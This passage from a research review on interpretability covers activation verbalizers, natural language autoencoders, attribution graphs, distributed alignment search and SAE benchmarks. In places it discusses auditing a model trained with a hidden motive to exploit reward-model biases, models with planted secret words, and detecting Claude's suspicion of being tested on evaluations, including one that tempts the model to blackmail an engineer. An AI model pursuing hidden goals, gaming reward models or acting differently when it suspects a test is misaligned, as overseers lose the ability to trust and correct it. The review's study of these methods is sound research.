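Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such methods need the activations at all. They took six kinds of questions from earlier tests, such as which currency a country uses, and compared two activation readers with an ordinary language model that saw only the text. The average accuracies were:

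| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reader without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A reader could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text from the activations and answering from general knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from activations at layer 15. An ordinary model given only the reconstruction did about as well as the trained reader on most of the questions.

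They then taught a model facts about invented people, including made-up foods and sports that were not in the reader's training data. Both readers scored zero on these facts, although the model had learned them. In the reverse test, the reader had learned the facts and the model hadn't. A faithful reader should have done no better than guessing, but the trained reader gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Each type had up to ten possible answers, so some of that could be luck, but the higher scores suggest that the reader was using facts it had learned itself.

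This casts some doubt on the best result for NLAs. In the auditing game, automated auditors with an NLA discovered the hidden motive without access to the training data. An SAE trained on the same general texts didn't help them do this. But the NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford study. Its descriptions, which sometimes named the study, might have come partly from what it had already learned. The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

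In one reply from supporters of these methods, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with invented people, assigning them real foods and sports at random. Their oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time, but its accuracy did not clearly depend on the amount of training.

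In a stronger test, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one unchanged describer to three models that had different secret words but read the same text, and got three different answers. Neither the text nor the describer's own knowledge can explain the difference, so it must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the secret word from most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

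A third reply concerns information that is in the text but hard to extract. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B had to identify attributes such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions clearly add something useful, but the describer is also a language model and may have inferred the native language itself, much as the tuned lens can infer Paris from France before the network does.

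The secret-word tests show that these readers can get information from activations that isn't in the text. But the secret words were planted, and *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that training makes planted behaviours unusually easy to find. Oracles did worse at finding states that arise in ordinary use.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, use "text inversion" to mean answering from nearby words. In one test, described in their post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing something, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, and gave the oracle each fragment's activations from both. The oracle gave the same answer for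 both versions of 53 fragments and never correctly identified what was missing.

The model may not have represented the missing length at those particular words, so the oracle could have been right to report no difference. Nobody has an independent way to check. The same oracles did detect when researchers slightly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, before the change was visible in its text, but this was again something the researchers had put there.

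More training on known answers does not always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from models with a planted concept can lose the ability to detect that concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on a natural deep feature, whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They couldn't know what the model believed in any one case, but they could predict when suspicion should be more common. Their NLA reported suspicion in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned suspicion. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the reported rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

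These results are consistent with the NLA detecting suspicion, but it could instead be detecting text that looks like a test. On one evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model often wrote that it suspected a test, which gave the researchers something close to a known answer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model's responses did. The researchers sampled only 50 words or word pieces from each long response, which explains part of the gap, but even the descriptions of activations right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

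## Whether interventions can replace a known answer

Even if nobody can look up what an activation represents, a researcher can change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. This test works at any layer of any trained network, without planting anything in it first. Those who think the methods carry over to deep layers rely heavily on this test, so their case depends largely on how much a successful intervention proves.

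### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, the researchers traced which features led to the answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE with 30 million features. An SAE rewrites the activations at one layer, whereas a transcoder's features imitate what the MLPs compute. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder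 gets wrong. With those parts fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these effects as edges. The researchers remove the weak nodes and edges, then manually group features with related meanings.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which, together with features for saying a capital, push the model towards "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the direct one.

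Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, and "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
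| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".

The swap is good evidence that these middle-layer features stand for Texas, or something very close to it. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", so the features can't simply be detecting it. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They also predicted a specific answer, "Sacramento", which random damage to the activations was very unlikely to produce.

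But the swap would have worked just as well if the features had stood for "the state whose capital is Austin". One of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government, and the experiment can't show whether that detail matters. Swapping the same features in other questions, such as which states border Texas, would narrow down what they represent.

### What the graph leaves out

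Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was guaranteed. The technique blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer can only respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. When the researchers asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for words that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model selected 1945, because that step depended on the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

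Error nodes are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, error nodes made up almost the whole graph over the scrambled words. The graph also normally omits inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, familiar names suppress Claude's features for being unable to answer a question.

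Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model with the method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

### A direction that works through an idle pathway

The Anthropic group found the Texas features without training them to change the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, does train for this. It looks for a direction v, of length 1, along which to patch. If h is the activation in one run and h′ is the activation in another, the patched activation is

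h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

DAS adjusts v until the patch makes the model answer as if the feature had its value from the other run.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so the output normally depends only on unit 3. Patching along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the desired effect, but it works by switching on unit 2, which the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

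They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

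Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A loss of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
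|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. The direction learned in the MLP depended heavily on those dimensions. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, even though that patch includes the learned direction. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

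They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Middle layers have many components on both sides, so the problem is probably common there. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream instead, because everything that reaches later layers at that position has to pass through it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" for these directions. They think the directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that interpretability methods ought to discover them.

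They also show that one of the tests can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal. But part of its direction has no effect on the output, because a rise in unit 3 can cancel a fall in unit 2. If we remove that part, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would also count as an illusion under this test.

Intervening on the MLP flipped 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this was a large effect for a single component, because three such components would reliably change the answer. The two groups also disagree about a test in which a learned direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues suspect that the direction means little more than "answer Rome", because Makelov and colleagues trained and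 tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

As the reply argues, removing the ineffective part isn't a reliable test by itself, but this objection doesn't affect the results for the whole MLP and for random weights. If an MLP with random weights can contain a direction that works, finding one in the trained MLP is poor evidence of what that MLP learned.

The MLP might still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that such exact cancellation is common. They also accept that rotating the axes of the three-unit network turns the "illusory" direction into the meaningful one. Calling the MLP direction an illusion therefore assumes that MLPs and attention heads are the right parts to divide the model into.

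### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose patching the whole state as a standard comparison. It requires no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. For small changes, they prove that if we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest.

Changing part of a model's state can move the answer further than changing the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the answer back. In one test, a small language model judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Just before the output, changing the state along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole review from positive to negative. The rest of the state must therefore move the answer back by about twice the effect of changing the review.

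Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of patching trained directions with the effect of patching the whole state at 18,221 places in six small models. Directions trained with the usual distributed alignment search (DAS) objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. Training the directions to match the whole state's effect removed most of this excess. At 4,300 places, the usual directions changed the answer even though patching the whole state had no significant effect, but most of these changes were small.

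The difference between the average activations of two classes, which Marks and Tegmark use for truth, had nearly the same effect as the whole state on most tasks. So the excess doesn't affect every method that intervenes along a direction. It is mainly a concern for methods that optimize for a larger effect.

### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

All these methods assume that a feature is a direction, or at least a flat subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption.

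Sutter and colleagues studied tests that compare a network with a proposed algorithm. A mapping assigns part of the activations to each variable in the algorithm. Researchers swap the part for one variable between two runs and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. DAS allows only rotations as mappings. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted mappings, under fairly mild conditions, any network can match any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for the task with Mary and John (indirect object identification), even though they can't do the task.

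A flexible mapping can identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself, a problem similar to the one Pimentel and colleagues raised about probes. After the swap, it can produce whichever activations make the network give the required answer. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performed.

A causal test therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes features, and in the middle layers we have to guess how. Directions are a reasonable guess, but some features, such as the days of the week, need a circle. Allowing more complicated shapes lets researchers find such features, but also makes it easier for a wrong explanation to pass the test. Even linear mappings can score too well. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues found these mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

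### SAE features against simpler methods

Researchers can also use interventions to compare SAE features with simpler alternatives. MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the layer's ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on the effect of the intervention. On an older benchmark, CausalGym, DAS's median score was two to three times that of patching the whole state. But this advantage can't explain why SAE features did no better than neurons.

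AxBench, published the same year by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tests whether methods can detect concepts in two Gemma-2 models and steer the models towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Simple methods such as the difference between averages were best at detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from labels of SAE features.

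Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found a partial explanation for the poor steering. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but features that respond to a clear pattern in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. When the researchers left out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. SAE directions can therefore be useful for steering, but the usual labels are a poor guide to which ones to use. (Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores also show that an SAE can do well on interventions with partly random directions.)

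### Clear labels with modest effects

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examines the gap between labels and effects in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with Mary and John. It proposes five stages: stating in advance what would count as a finding, extracting candidate features, intervening on them, repeating the tests under changed conditions, and measuring how well the features work as monitors.

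Munigety trained a small SAE, with 1,024 directions, at layer 9. For each of 16 names, one of its features fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the model's log-odds for the corresponding name by 0.67 on average, from about 3.7. Other answers hardly changed. So the features influence the answer as their labels suggest, but not by much.

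The model still got 98% of the answers right with 15 such features removed at once. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to solve the task. That may be true, but the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so a typical prompt probably lost only one or two relevant features. Removing all the features related to one name would have been a harder test.

High selectivity didn't mean a large effect. The "Sid" feature fired more than 300 times as strongly when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34. Removing the "Jane" feature caused a drop of 1.16, although its selectivity ratio was only about 19. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, which could be due to chance with so few features.

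Munigety then reworded the prompts, for example by changing "John gave" to "it was John who handed". The features still fired strongly and recognized the name perfectly, but removing one had an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.89 in a second measurement with the original wording. A label can therefore remain accurate about when a feature fires even as the feature's effect on the answer shrinks. The smaller effect would matter to anyone who wanted to control the model by changing the feature, but not for a monitor that only has to recognize the name.

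### Are interventions harder to interpret at depth?

Later layers can hide the effect of an intervention. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a component of a language model, later components could make up for the loss, so the removed component can seem less important than it is. An edit near the input has the most later layers that could compensate for it, and an edit at the very end has none. Near the input, though, we can check features directly and depend less on interventions.

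An edit can also create a state that the network never produces by itself. The patch to the three-unit network did this by making unit 2 active. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that interventions can push activations outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways. The Dallas experiments carry some of this risk, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which they never take in normal use. Some swaps also required a stronger edit, especially when the new place wasn't a US state.

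Attention can make such effects larger. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film review example, patching the whole state at the verb in a middle layer moved the answer 0.09 times as far as changing the entire review did, while editing a learned direction moved it 0.86 times as far. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when they froze the attention patterns, so the edit had worked mainly by changing where later layers attended. Across all the places they tested, freezing attention removed 58% of the difference.

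Predictions also get worse as an effect passes through more layers. Anthropic's researchers made the same changes to a replacement model and to the language model it imitates. One layer later, the effects in the two models were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Errors did not build up this way over the five layers of the hand-built curve detector.

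The number of layers between an edit and its measured effect therefore seems to matter more than depth. The effect of an edit in the middle of a network still has to pass through many layers, and researchers can't check the feature directly instead.

### Does the direction matter, or is its label right?

An intervention that avoids these problems shows that a direction can affect the output. It also supports the direction's label if few other labels would have predicted the same result.

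"Sacramento" was strong evidence for the labels "Texas" and "California" because few other labels would have predicted it. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar result in poetry. Before writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

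The label "this statement is false" leads to a much less specific prediction. Changing the feature should move the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, but so might changing a feature for unlikely wording or for the word "FALSE". With only two possible answers, many wrong labels lead to the same prediction. Researchers can rule some of them out by changing the same feature in negated statements, statements on other topics and questions with more than two answers. But, as with controls for probes, they can only test for confusions they have thought of. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, they have tested an intervention without showing that only one meaning fits.

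Even with the right label, an intervention can give a misleading idea of why a model did something. Lindsey and colleagues also studied the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing its features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the attribution graph showed that those features contributed only weakly to the original answer. Features active for recipes in general, such as one for herbs, contributed more, so the model had apparently also learned a simple habit of recommending chocolate. The intervention alone would seem to confirm that the hidden motive was responsible, and would not have revealed this habit.
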